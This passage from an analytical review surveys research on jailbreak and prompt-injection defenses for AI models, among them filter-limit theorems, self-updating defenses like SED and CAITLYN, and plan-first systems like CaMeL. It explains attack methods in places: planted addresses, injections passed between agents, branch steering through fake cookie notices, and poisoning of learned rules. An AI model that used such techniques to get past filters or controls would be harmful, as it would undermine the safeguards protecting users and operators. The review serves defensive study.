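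They used these values to forecast how often a human attacker, with an assumed score of 0.898, would succeed against future models. Suppose the target scores 0.95. The attacker's term is ln(0.898 / 0.102) = 2.175 and the target's is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944, so δ is −0.769. The right-hand side is then 1.73 × (−0.769) − 0.79 = −2.12, which gives a success rate of about 11%. The same attacker would succeed about 31% of the time against a target with the same score as the attacker, and 89% of the time against a target scoring 0.62, roughly the score of the strongest attacking model in the study.

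Under this relation, a target with a fixed score becomes less safe as attackers improve. Even a target that grows more capable becomes less safe if attackers improve faster. But the study did not raise one model's capability while holding its safety training constant. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and better safeguards, so some of the apparent benefit of capability may come from the safeguards.

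Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues left these models out of the median and attribute their resistance to unusually heavy safety training, which also made some of them refuse harmless requests. The curve is uncertain for very large gaps. At a δ of −3.5, the predicted median success rate is about 0.1%, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that rates beyond that point stayed at or below 20%.

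General ability can also be a poor guide to attacking ability, as the weak Go player that beat KataGo showed. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model with specialized training could similarly break the relation they found. They note that such attackers have often worked poorly against newer targets, though one that can practice on the new target might not have this problem.

### Filters with less time than the model they guard

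These results all come from particular models and attacks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about filters that screen a language model's prompts. In this setting, developers can test prompts on the model while they train the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights when in use.

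The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes at least a set amount of step-by-step computation, even with many processors. Cryptographers have proposed several, but their security depends on unproven mathematical assumptions.

Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts make the model produce harmful output, and they take about as much computation to produce as the harmless ones.

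The theorem proves that such a model exists but does not show that any model in use has this weakness. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but note that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorem does not apply to filters that examine the model's internals or filters that run for as long as the model does. Its limit is on the filter's running time, so even a filter with extensive knowledge would fail if it had too little time.

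Ball and colleagues see little use for a filter as powerful as the model it guards, since people could use the filter's technology in place of the untrusted model. This argument is weaker for a filter with a fixed purpose. A system that only recognizes attacks could use as much computation as a general assistant and still be unable to do the assistant's work, and its owner might pay for the extra computation to gain safety.

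Their further theorems do not require the filter to be weaker than the model. If the model cooperates with the attacker using cryptographic keys, no practical filter can recognize the harmful prompts, even one that runs for longer than the model. There can also be harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, but only if nobody can feasibly detect the harm by examining the output. A complex plan whose effects appear only when someone carries it out might be an example.

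### Absolute or relative power

Even when two sides are equally capable, one can have the advantage because it gets more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. When it attacked itself, with the defender reasoning at length and the attacker unable to see that reasoning, the defender resisted 87% of attacks if the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the largest query budget.

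Most of the evidence therefore concerns the defender's position relative to the attacker. The experiments did not establish an amount of computation that makes a defender safe from every attacker, or a minimum below which every defender fails. "Limited optimization power" usefully explains a failure only if it means less power than the attacker could use against the defender. The main exceptions are ambiguous rules and the cases in Ball and colleagues' further theorems, where a more powerful defender would face the same difficulty.

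This weakens the objection to Drexler's proposal, because he wants defenders to have far more resources than any attacker. The failure of a filter that uses little computing power against a well-equipped research team is weak evidence about a contest in which the defender has more resources. But a defender with more computing power in total may still have less available for the message under attack. Suppose a defender has a thousand times as much computing power as an attacker and divides it equally among a million messages a day. An attacker who concentrates on one message can use a thousand times as much computing power on it as the defender does. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by reserving long reasoning for suspicious or high-stakes messages, or by using more computing power for training, which protects every later message without extra computation.

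## Language-model defenses that are updated after each attack

The Go studies left open whether faster updates would help a defender. Some newer defenses for language models change after each successful attack they detect. One kind keeps a memory of past failures and consults it on later inputs, while another installs new detection rules. The purpose of these defenses stays the same, so they help show how much a narrow defense can gain from updates alone.

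### From fixed guardrails to repeated repair

Guardrails are the filters and rules that developers put around a language model. Vassilev (2026) argued that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible attack. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) report this result in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* and work out what changes when the defender can keep repairing the guardrails.

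Vassilev's result means that every fixed set of guardrails misses at least one attack, though not necessarily the same one. A defender who keeps updating might therefore eventually stop any particular attack, even if no version of the defense stops every attack.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, defense proceeds in rounds. In each round the defender learns of some successful attacks, whether from automated tests, human testers or real incidents, and then updates the defense. The model assumes that in every round the defender has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. It also assumes that an attack found in one round no longer works in the next, and that later updates never undo earlier protection. If there are N possible attacks, and T is the first round by which the defense covers them all, then

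P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

A single attack goes undiscovered in one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and in t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The probability that at least one of the N attacks is still undiscovered after t rounds is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which gives the bound.

Suppose there are 10,000 attacks (N), ε is 0.01, and the defender accepts a 5% chance (δ) that something remains open. Majumdar and Chavan's simplified formula for the number of rounds, ln(N/δ)/ε, gives ln(200,000)/0.01, or about 1,221. The original, slightly tighter bound gives 1,215.

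The number of attacks has little effect on the number of rounds. With ten billion attacks instead of 10,000, the simplified formula gives 2,603 rounds, only about twice as many. The chance of discovery matters much more, since an ε of 0.001 would raise the original figure to 12,207.

An ε of 0.01 is also more demanding than it looks. If all 10,000 attacks are open at the start, the defender has to find about 100 of them on average in the first round. A defender who tests one randomly chosen attack per round would need about 98,000 rounds on average to find and repair them all.

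Repairs that generalize can make up for slow discovery. If the 10,000 attacks fall into 100 families of equal size, and repairing one attack blocks its whole family, the same random testing takes about 519 rounds on average to find an attack from every family. KataGo's trouble with variations of the cyclic attack suggests that real repairs may not generalize this well.

### Why an infinite number of attacks leaves something open

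If attackers can write text of any length, the number of possible attacks is infinite. If we number the attacks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each update stops the next one, the defense eventually stops any given attack. But infinitely many attacks still work after every update. After update 500, for example, attack 501 and all later ones still work.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions, the defender eventually covers each particular attack permanently. However, it may never reach a round by which it has covered all of them, and it cannot if each update adds only finitely many attacks. The guarantee is therefore of little help to someone under attack, because the attacker needs only one method that works today.

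A limit on text length makes the number of possible attacks finite, so a defense could in principle cover them all. But that number is still enormous, and developers keep increasing the amount of text their models can read. Each increase allows attacks that did not fit before, such as longer many-shot attacks.

The model is therefore a limited answer to Vassilev's result. It shows that changing a defense can overcome a weakness that every fixed defense has, but only if discovery, repair and retention all work, and that has to be tested experimentally.

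### A defense that remembers its failures

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, test a system of the same name (SED). It keeps the language model's weights frozen and builds a store of policies from the model's failures. After the model finishes a task, a judge, which is a separate call to the same model, reads the full record and decides whether the model did something harmful.

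If the judge finds harm, SED saves the record and writes up to three short policies based on it. Each policy describes when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. SED arranges the policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. Before each new task, it adds the three most relevant policies to the model's instructions, along with the general rules directly above them.

The main tests against adaptive attacks used the harmful requests in HarmBench. Two automated attackers, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, rewrote their prompts in response to the defended model's answers and had a limited number of queries for each request. The tests compared SED with two static jailbreak defenses: Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a store of known risks. The table shows the attack success rate by request for three open models.

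| Model | Attacker | No defense | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |
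| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

SED did best in every row, and by a wide margin on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was the weakest of the three models when undefended. On the other two models, SafeHarbor came within four percentage points of SED in three of the four comparisons.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of memory, because the defenses differ in many other ways. Le and colleagues therefore also added SED's parts to DeepSeek-V4-Flash one at a time. Showing the model records of earlier successful attacks reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 50.0% to 19.7%. Turning those records into policies reduced it to 14.0%, and arranging the policies in a tree reduced it to 7.8%. The records alone accounted for about 70% of the total reduction.

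The judge's ability is unlikely to explain the gain, because GuardAgent used the same underlying model to check each proposed action against fixed safety rules and reduced X-Teaming's success rate only to 47.4%.

### Frozen and growing memory

All of those versions of SED kept adding to their memory during the test. To see whether this mattered, the researchers froze the memory after the first 100 requests and let X-Teaming continue. On GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defense, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% with the growing one.

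This comparison nearly isolates one property, since both versions had the same model, purpose and method of using the policies. Being static across inputs therefore explains some of the failures. But the frozen memory provided ten of the 14 points of improvement, so a defense that had learned from a good set of attacks could stop learning and keep most of its advantage.

The four-point difference comes from a single run, so part of it may be chance. It may also understate the benefit of growth, because the totals appear to include the first 100 requests, when both versions were still learning.

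The frozen memory may have done so well partly because the attacks had a lot in common. At one point, SED's memory for HarmBench contained only 17 failures and 12 policies. If most attacks belong to a few families, a defender can learn them early, as in the example with 100 families above. Continued learning would be more valuable against an attacker who invents a new family, though Le and colleagues warn that SED may do worse against attacks that differ greatly from past failures.

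The attackers also had less information than some in Nasr and colleagues' study. They could see the model's answers but not the policies stored in SED's memory, and they did not train against SED in advance. An attacker with a copy of that memory might find gaps in it much faster. SED's results are promising, but nobody has yet reported an outside attempt to break it.

SED's dependence on its judge is another weakness. The judge has no access to the benchmark's labels, so the system can run without a person to classify each case. But if an attack leads both the model and the judge to classify the outcome as harmless, SED stores nothing and the attack can work again. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, the chance of discovering such an attack may be zero, in which case no number of rounds guarantees a repair.

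### A defense that writes its own rules

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes its detection rules instead of the model's instructions. It is designed to inspect files, web pages and other outside text before an AI assistant reads them. It starts with 24 defensive "skills", of which 14 are small programs that look for known patterns or prepare text and 10 are instructions for a language model.

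When an attack gets through, CAITLYN uses a language model to write a new detection program. A separate program then tests the new one and accepts it only if it catches every supplied example of the attack and flags at most one of five harmless samples. Another filter later removes rules that are too broad. CAITLYN's updates resemble ordinary security updates between releases, except that software writes and tests them.

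Liang and colleagues tested this on 200 prompt injections in nine families, all written to look like ordinary information. In one, a file lists a genuine security contact and then an address the attacker controls. With CAITLYN's original skills, the attacks succeeded in 77.0% to 79.5% of cases, depending on which of three assistants read the text. After CAITLYN added four new rules, they succeeded in 38.5% to 39.5%.

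The average combines very different results across attack families. Success rates in three families fell from at least 96% to between zero and 4%. In four others they remained between 83% and 100%, because the new rules did not detect those attacks. The remaining two families had never succeeded against any of the assistants, even without a defense. The examples used to write the rules came from half of the 200 cases, so the overall figures are only partly a test on new cases.

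A second experiment introduced the families one at a time and tested CAITLYN on 100 cases that it had not used to write rules. CAITLYN detected 16 of them at the start and 30 at the end, while its false alarm rate stayed at 1.6%. All 14 additional detections came from two small families. Ten were in a family that had never succeeded against the assistants in the first experiment, so catching them would have prevented little harm.

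This experiment suggests that frequent updates have an advantage. When CAITLYN received the failures from all nine families at once, it could not write any acceptable rule, apparently because the examples were too varied, but it produced four rules when it worked on one family at a time. A developer who saves up attacks for a single large update may find the failures harder to fix, at least with this method.

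Repair was the weakest step. In the first experiment, 59 of CAITLYN's 77 attempts to write rules produced nothing that passed the tests. The other 18 produced 24 rules, of which only four survived the filter for broad rules. Majumdar and Chavan's result still holds when repairs sometimes fail, if failed repairs do no damage and every attack has some minimum chance of repair. If 18 in 77 repairs succeeded in their model, the earlier figure of 1,221 rounds would rise to about 5,200. But for some of CAITLYN's attack families, the chance of repair may be close to zero.

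### Attackers who adapt to the update

Liang and colleagues also gave an attacker the source code of the four new rules. The attacker had up to five attempts to rewrite each of 113 attacks that CAITLYN had blocked, and after each attempt it learned whether the new version got through. It got 38 of the 113 attacks through.

In 50 of the 113 cases, the attacker could not succeed because the rules matched the attacker's target itself, such as a web address, and the test did not allow the attacker to change the target. A real attacker could often register another address. The attacker succeeded in 60% of the 63 cases it could rewrite.

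Liang and colleagues then gave CAITLYN the 38 successful versions. One further update produced a single rule that caught all of them, but the false-alarm rate on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. For a service that reads a million harmless documents a day, that would be 20,000 false alarms instead of 4,000.

The researchers conclude that CAITLYN quickly fixes the weaknesses that adaptive attackers find. Their result supports this for the 38 known attacks, but they did not report letting the attacker try again after the update. A fair test of the updated defense would do this and let the attacker read the new rule first. If each later round also added 1.6 points to the false alarm rate, ten rounds would bring the rate above 16%. The experiment with nine families shows that new rules don't always raise the false alarm rate, but the attacker in that experiment was not responding to the new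 rules.

Experiments with several rounds give reason for caution. Nine rounds of retraining did not protect KataGo from the next adversary. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NETGUISE*, found something similar with programs that classify encrypted network traffic. After four rounds in which both sides retrained, attackers still disguised 43.5% of connections as a chosen application, although they could see a connection's opening packets before altering them.

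Developers of leading language models run a slower version of this cycle. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which includes automated attacks on Gemini, further training on such attacks, and new adaptive tests on Gemini 2.5. Nasr and colleagues' search attack later succeeded on most tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro with nearly every added defense, so training on earlier attacks had not made the model secure against later ones. The training may still have made the attack less successful, but nobody tested this by running the same attack on a version of Gemini without it.

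The evidence on OpenAI's models is similar. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacking model had time to learn from each release and still often succeeded against the last release.

None of these studies tests a defender and an attacker who both update continuously at the same speed. In CAITLYN's adaptive test, the defense did not change during the attack, and in the SED tests, the attackers did not know what the memory contained. So it is still unclear whether a defender who updates within minutes of each attack could stay ahead of an attacker who adapts just as quickly.

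### Lost protection and false lessons

Updating a defense can also damage protection it already had. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training. Training on attacks had a similar side effect in the work of He and colleagues.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers keep a growing collection of past attacks and harmless inputs. An update would be acceptable only if it blocked every attack in the collection and let all the harmless inputs through. The harmless inputs prevent a developer from passing the test with a filter that blocks everything. To demonstrate the idea, they used Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs, to build a checker for some attacks.

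A collection of known attacks guarantees protection only against the attacks it contains, and an attacker may only need to paraphrase one of them to succeed. A single retest is also unreliable, because a language model may respond differently each time. An attack that works 5% of the time will fail a single retest 95% of the time, making the vulnerability look fixed. A developer would need to see the attack fail 59 times in a row to be 95% confident that its true success rate was below 5%.

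A defense that adds separate rules or memories can keep old protection more easily than one that retrains a single network, because a new rule can leave the old ones unchanged. In CAITLYN's test with nine attack families, the number of detections in earlier families never fell. But CAITLYN also gradually retires rules that nothing triggers to keep its library manageable, so an attacker who waited long enough might be able to reuse an old attack.

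Updating can also make a defense worse when no one is attacking it. Le and colleagues tested SED on harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of work with software tools. The model's average score was 66.9% with no memory, 64.7% with a frozen set of policies from earlier attacks, and 63.1% when SED kept learning during the harmless tasks. The loss is small, but the static version did better than the one that kept learning. SED's judge had mistaken some legitimate tasks, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website, for harmful ones, and the resulting policies interfered with similar work.

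### Poisoned updates

An attacker who knows that a defense learns from attacks can try to control what it learns, which isn't possible with a defense that never changes after release. For example, the attacker might submit a fake attack that closely resembles ordinary invoices, in the hope that the resulting rule will block real ones. If the defense accepts rules from outside, the attacker could also submit a rule with a deliberate gap.

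Memory creates a similar risk. Le and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers planted false experiences in an assistant's memory and compromised its later sessions. SED writes its policies from records that may contain the attacker's words, and places them among the model's most trusted instructions. If some of the attacker's text survived in a policy, the model might treat it as a rule. Le and colleagues' main experiments do not test this.

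Liang and colleagues built several protections into CAITLYN. The model that writes rules gets a summary of the triggering attack's features, such as length and keywords, and a few similar past attacks, but not the attack itself. Users' systems do not share attacks or rules by default, and if an owner turns sharing on, contributed rules must pass automatic tests, a separate AI review and a human audit before release. The researchers did not test these protections against a poisoning attempt, and they acknowledge that a plausible malicious contribution might get past the experts.

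The precautions also slow down repairs. By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between attempts to write rules and makes at most ten attempts a day, so that attackers cannot run up its costs. An attacker might use up those ten attempts with decoys and then launch the real attack. Removing the limit would expose the owner to the costs, and removing human review would speed up the sharing of bad rules as well as good ones.

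Defenders thus face a trade-off between speed and trust, which they can reduce by applying some updates sooner than others. For instance, a new rule that only sends suspicious messages to a person could take effect at once, while a rule that blocks messages or allows something previously forbidden could wait for review. CAITLYN does something similar for suspected attacks it has no copy of. It runs the new rule for a trial period without blocking anything, and activates it only if the rule catches a confirmed attack and raises no false alarms.

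### Repair delay and the first success

Even a perfect repair comes too late to prevent the attack that prompted it. Majumdar and Chavan study this delay in a second model, a Stackelberg game. The defender first chooses how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding how hard to search.

Both sides then race to find the same flaw. If the attacker puts in effort a, and each unit of effort finds flaws at rate r, the chance that the attacker gets there first is

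ra / (ra + m)

where m is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes the flaw before an attack. If the attacker wins, the defender repairs the system at rate μ, so the attacker has access for an average time of 1/μ. Let v be what the attacker gains per unit of time with access, and c the cost of a unit of effort. The attacker then has no reason to search if

m · μ ≥ v · r / c

The defender can therefore deter the attacker by finding flaws sooner, repairing them faster, or both. In the basic example, m, μ, r and c are all 1 and v is 4. The left side is 1 and the right side is 4, so attacking is worthwhile, and an attacker who chooses the best level of effort succeeds half the time. Doubling both of the defender's rates would raise the left side to 4 and end the attack.

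Faster repair can help even when it doesn't fully deter attackers. Majumdar and Chavan model a cheaper attack against two defenders, one who can invest only in finding flaws and one who can also invest in faster repair. The attacker succeeds 58% of the time against either, but the average time with access falls from 0.58 units against the first defender to 0.25 against the second. These numbers come from an illustration of the model, not from real attacks.

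Deterrence becomes harder when the attacker values access more. If v were 400 in the basic example, the attacker would succeed 95% of the time, and the defender would have to multiply both rates by 20 to deter it. An unbounded agent might value access to computers or money very highly, so a defense that deters ordinary criminals might not deter it.

In the model, harm also grows in proportion to the time an attacker has access. This fits an attacker who sends spam from a stolen account, because closing the account ends the benefit, but not one who copies a password file in the first second or opens a valve at a chemical plant. Repairing the flaw an hour later would not undo that damage. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that when a defender learns of an attack from a real incident, their guarantee of eventual protection does not cover the initial harm.

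SED's results show the same limit. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded with 98 against the undefended model and 10 against SED. The earliest requests succeeded while SED's memory was still empty. If any of those 10 had caused irreversible harm, the low success rate on later requests would not have prevented it.

Defenders can find many of these failures before an attacker does. SED can start with policies drawn from attacks its developers have already recorded, and Drexler's plan relies on simulated attacks before anyone deploys the defense. But attackers can also prepare, by practicing on a copy of the defense.

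Sharing updates helps when an attacker has many targets. If a thousand companies use the same defense and share repairs quickly, the repair made after the first attack can protect the other 999, unless the attacker strikes them all at once. This is a strong reason to update defenses against fraud, spam and theft from many small victims, but a much weaker one when a defense guards something irreplaceable, because the defender has to stop the first attack without having learned from it.

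## Prompt-injection defenses that enforce a written policy

A defense can stop a new attack if the attack needs a step that the defense never allows. Conventional security software often works this way. A file server, for example, checks whether the user has permission to open a file, rather than whether the request looks malicious. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applied the same idea to AI assistants in a system called CaMeL. CaMeL is one of the plan-first defenses that Nasr and colleagues left out when they broke twelve others.

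CaMeL is as narrow as any of those twelve defenses. Its only purpose is to protect an assistant from prompt injection, which it does by enforcing written rules with ordinary code. If attackers could always break a narrow, unchanging defense by studying it, they should be able to break CaMeL too.

### Sending Bob a document

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. CaMeL treats the request as trusted and the notes as untrusted, since someone else may have planted an instruction in them. The example comes from the CaMeL paper, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it in detail.

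CaMeL gives the request to a "privileged" language model that never sees the notes. This model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it to that address. The program therefore fixes the assistant's possible actions before the assistant reads any untrusted text.

An interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program. To get the address, it passes the notes to a second, "quarantined" model, which cannot use tools. The interpreter stores the returned value without showing it to the privileged model. An instruction in the notes to delete the user's files has no effect, because no step in the program deletes files and the quarantined model cannot add one.

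Willison had proposed this separation of two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an attacker could still plant a false address in the notes, and the program would run exactly as written and send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and how anything derived from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and the tags, then allows or denies the call. The policy is a short Python function written in advance. It might let the assistant read email freely but send messages only to trusted recipients. Because Bob's address came from the notes, the assistant would have to ask the user before sending the document, unless the address was already on a trusted list.

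### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee has two parts. First, the assistant's tool calls follow a plan based only on trusted information. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this "control-flow integrity". Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the assistant takes, but it cannot add a branch. Second, every tool call obeys the policies.

CaMeL is static at all three levels. It writes a new program for each request, but before the attacker's text arrives, so the program is not a response to the attack. The interpreter does not adapt to past attacks and uses very little computation to check a policy. Yet no wording of the notes can add a step to the program, however much computation the attacker has.

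Narrowness makes these defenses more secure, because limiting what the assistant can do also limits what an attacker can make it do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) collected several designs of this kind. In their abstract, which Willison quotes, they explain that the designs deliberately prevent assistants from "solving arbitrary tasks".

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended system. They described the 77% as solved "with provable security", but they argue for that security from the design and give no formal proof that the interpreter enforces the rules correctly.

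Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, re-ran CaMeL with its policies off and on, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also tested Randori, an assistant they built on similar principles. Each system attempted 16 tasks three times without an attack, then faced nine planted instructions per task. Some CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, and the table excludes them.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
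|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool that would never appear in the plan for that task. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, but another group found a similar loss on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Its own policy-based system completed 15 tasks with the policies off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7.

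Many of the lost tasks require what the policies forbid. If a user asks the assistant to pay a bill, the amount and account number come from a file that someone else wrote. Having a person approve each payment would recover some of these tasks, but people who see many approval requests tend to start agreeing to all of them. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, had recently fallen for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

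Before receiving any outside data, Randori's planning model can instead approve a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose. This recovers some of the lost tasks but slightly reduces security. Both successful attacks on Randori replaced the contents of a file that the user had told the assistant to read and use to make a payment.

These are all stock attacks, so low success rates on them are weak evidence about attackers who adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with no added defense resisted all 949 attacks in their version of AgentDojo, but they warn that stronger attacks might still succeed. The case for CaMeL depends mainly on the argument that certain attacks are impossible, and researchers can check that argument for mistakes.

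### Mistakes in the enforcement

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leak secret information. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a customer's bank balance is low. CaMeL tags the variable as secret only if the change takes place. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and public, so CaMeL allows the program to send it to an outsider, who learns that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this type of leak since the 1970s.

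Data can also leak through the code around the interpreter, which lets the privileged model try again when a program fails but does not track data. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry may reveal a little more of that secret. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

These gaps break CaMeL's guarantees, since its tracking is supposed to prevent such flows. None of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gaps, but an adaptive attacker who read the code might. Developers can fix them in a new release without changing CaMeL's purpose. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for assistants, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. The proof does not rule out leaks that occur when a program fails to finish, or exceptions that a planner declares.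 Randori runs on this language.

### Several secure agents in one insecure system

A guarantee that holds for each system separately can also fail when people connect the systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents without policies. One read a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

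The coordinator correctly treated the database text as untrusted and kept it from its own planner. But it included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted requests from the coordinator just as CaMeL trusts requests from a user. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

Each agent did what its guarantee required, but the messaging agent's guarantee depended on the assumption that its request was trustworthy, and the coordinator had made that assumption false. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in every hierarchy of two or more such agents in which some tool returns untrusted text, if the agents can freely pass one tool's results to another.

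Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents had crossed between agents in this way.

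The restrictions again made the assistants less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL agents had an average completion rate 21.6 percentage points lower than undefended agents, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, separate CaMeL lowered the rate by only 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to choose all its steps before the contents of the data were known.

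This result matters for Drexler's proposal because he relies on many services working together. Proving each service secure would not be enough if one could turn an attacker's text into instructions for another.

### Attacks that obey the rules

Other attacks succeed even though the enforcement works and its assumptions hold. According to Garby and colleagues, the original CaMeL evaluation counted two successful injections. In one, the user had told the assistant to make a payment according to a file that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers had placed this case outside their threat model. The other was probably not a real attack. The assistant had quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as obeying the injected instruction.

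In the re-run without policies, two attacks succeeded on a task where the user told the assistant to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner had written a program with a branch for every kind of instruction the file might contain, so the plan already included every step the attacker wanted.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading undefended models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

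More branches in a plan give an attacker more to choose from. For example, if a plan includes a step that closes any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one can get the assistant to click on it and open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy could stop this attack if it could recognize a harmful click, but a click is only a pair of screen coordinates, and the same coordinates might log a user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues expect any defense of this part of the system to be probabilistic, which would bring back the difficulties of learned detectors.

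Some rules are also hard to express as a check on one tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a company's security team that requires every open incident ticket to be resolved or passed to a specialist before the assistant finishes. The assistant breaks this rule by omitting a step, so checking each call separately would miss it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the assistant's program into a mathematical model and checks every path through it before the program runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of the violation and can revise the plan. To keep the check feasible, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

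*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI assistants and defenses against them, adds that an attacker may be able to combine several permitted data flows to get a forbidden result. A system can therefore enforce each rule perfectly and still allow the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

### DRIFT outside its purpose

In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can write complete policies for an assistant in advance, so fixed policies either miss attacks or block useful work. Their system, also called DRIFT, starts with a plan based on the user's request but lets the assistant take unplanned steps that only read data. It allows unplanned steps that change data or contact someone only if a language model judges that they fit what the user wanted. Another language model removes suspicious instructions from what the assistant has read.

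DRIFT therefore changes its rules during a task, but its purpose remains fixed. It protects the user from other people's instructions and treats the user's own request as legitimate. Le and colleagues compared DRIFT and other defenses with their own memory-based defense. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DTap benchmark tests assistants against both planted instructions and malicious users.

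| Test | Source of the attack | No defense | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Planted text | 49.0% | 3.7% |
| DTap, coding | Planted text | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| DTap, coding | User | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| DTap, customer records | Planted text | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| DTap, customer records | User | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| HarmBench, X-Teaming | User | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo | User | 98.0% | 79.7% |

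DRIFT stopped most of the prompt injections on AgentDojo, but any effect it had on the X-Teaming jailbreaks was within the margin of chance. Because the AgentDojo injections were fixed in advance and X-Teaming is adaptive, the difference in results could reflect the attacker's ability to adapt as well as the purpose of the defense.

The DTap results make a fairer comparison because both kinds of attack come from the same benchmark. On the coding tasks, DRIFT prevented about three quarters of the planted-text attacks that succeeded without it, but only about one in 23 of those from users. DRIFT also gave some protection against AutoDAN-Turbo, so the division is not absolute.

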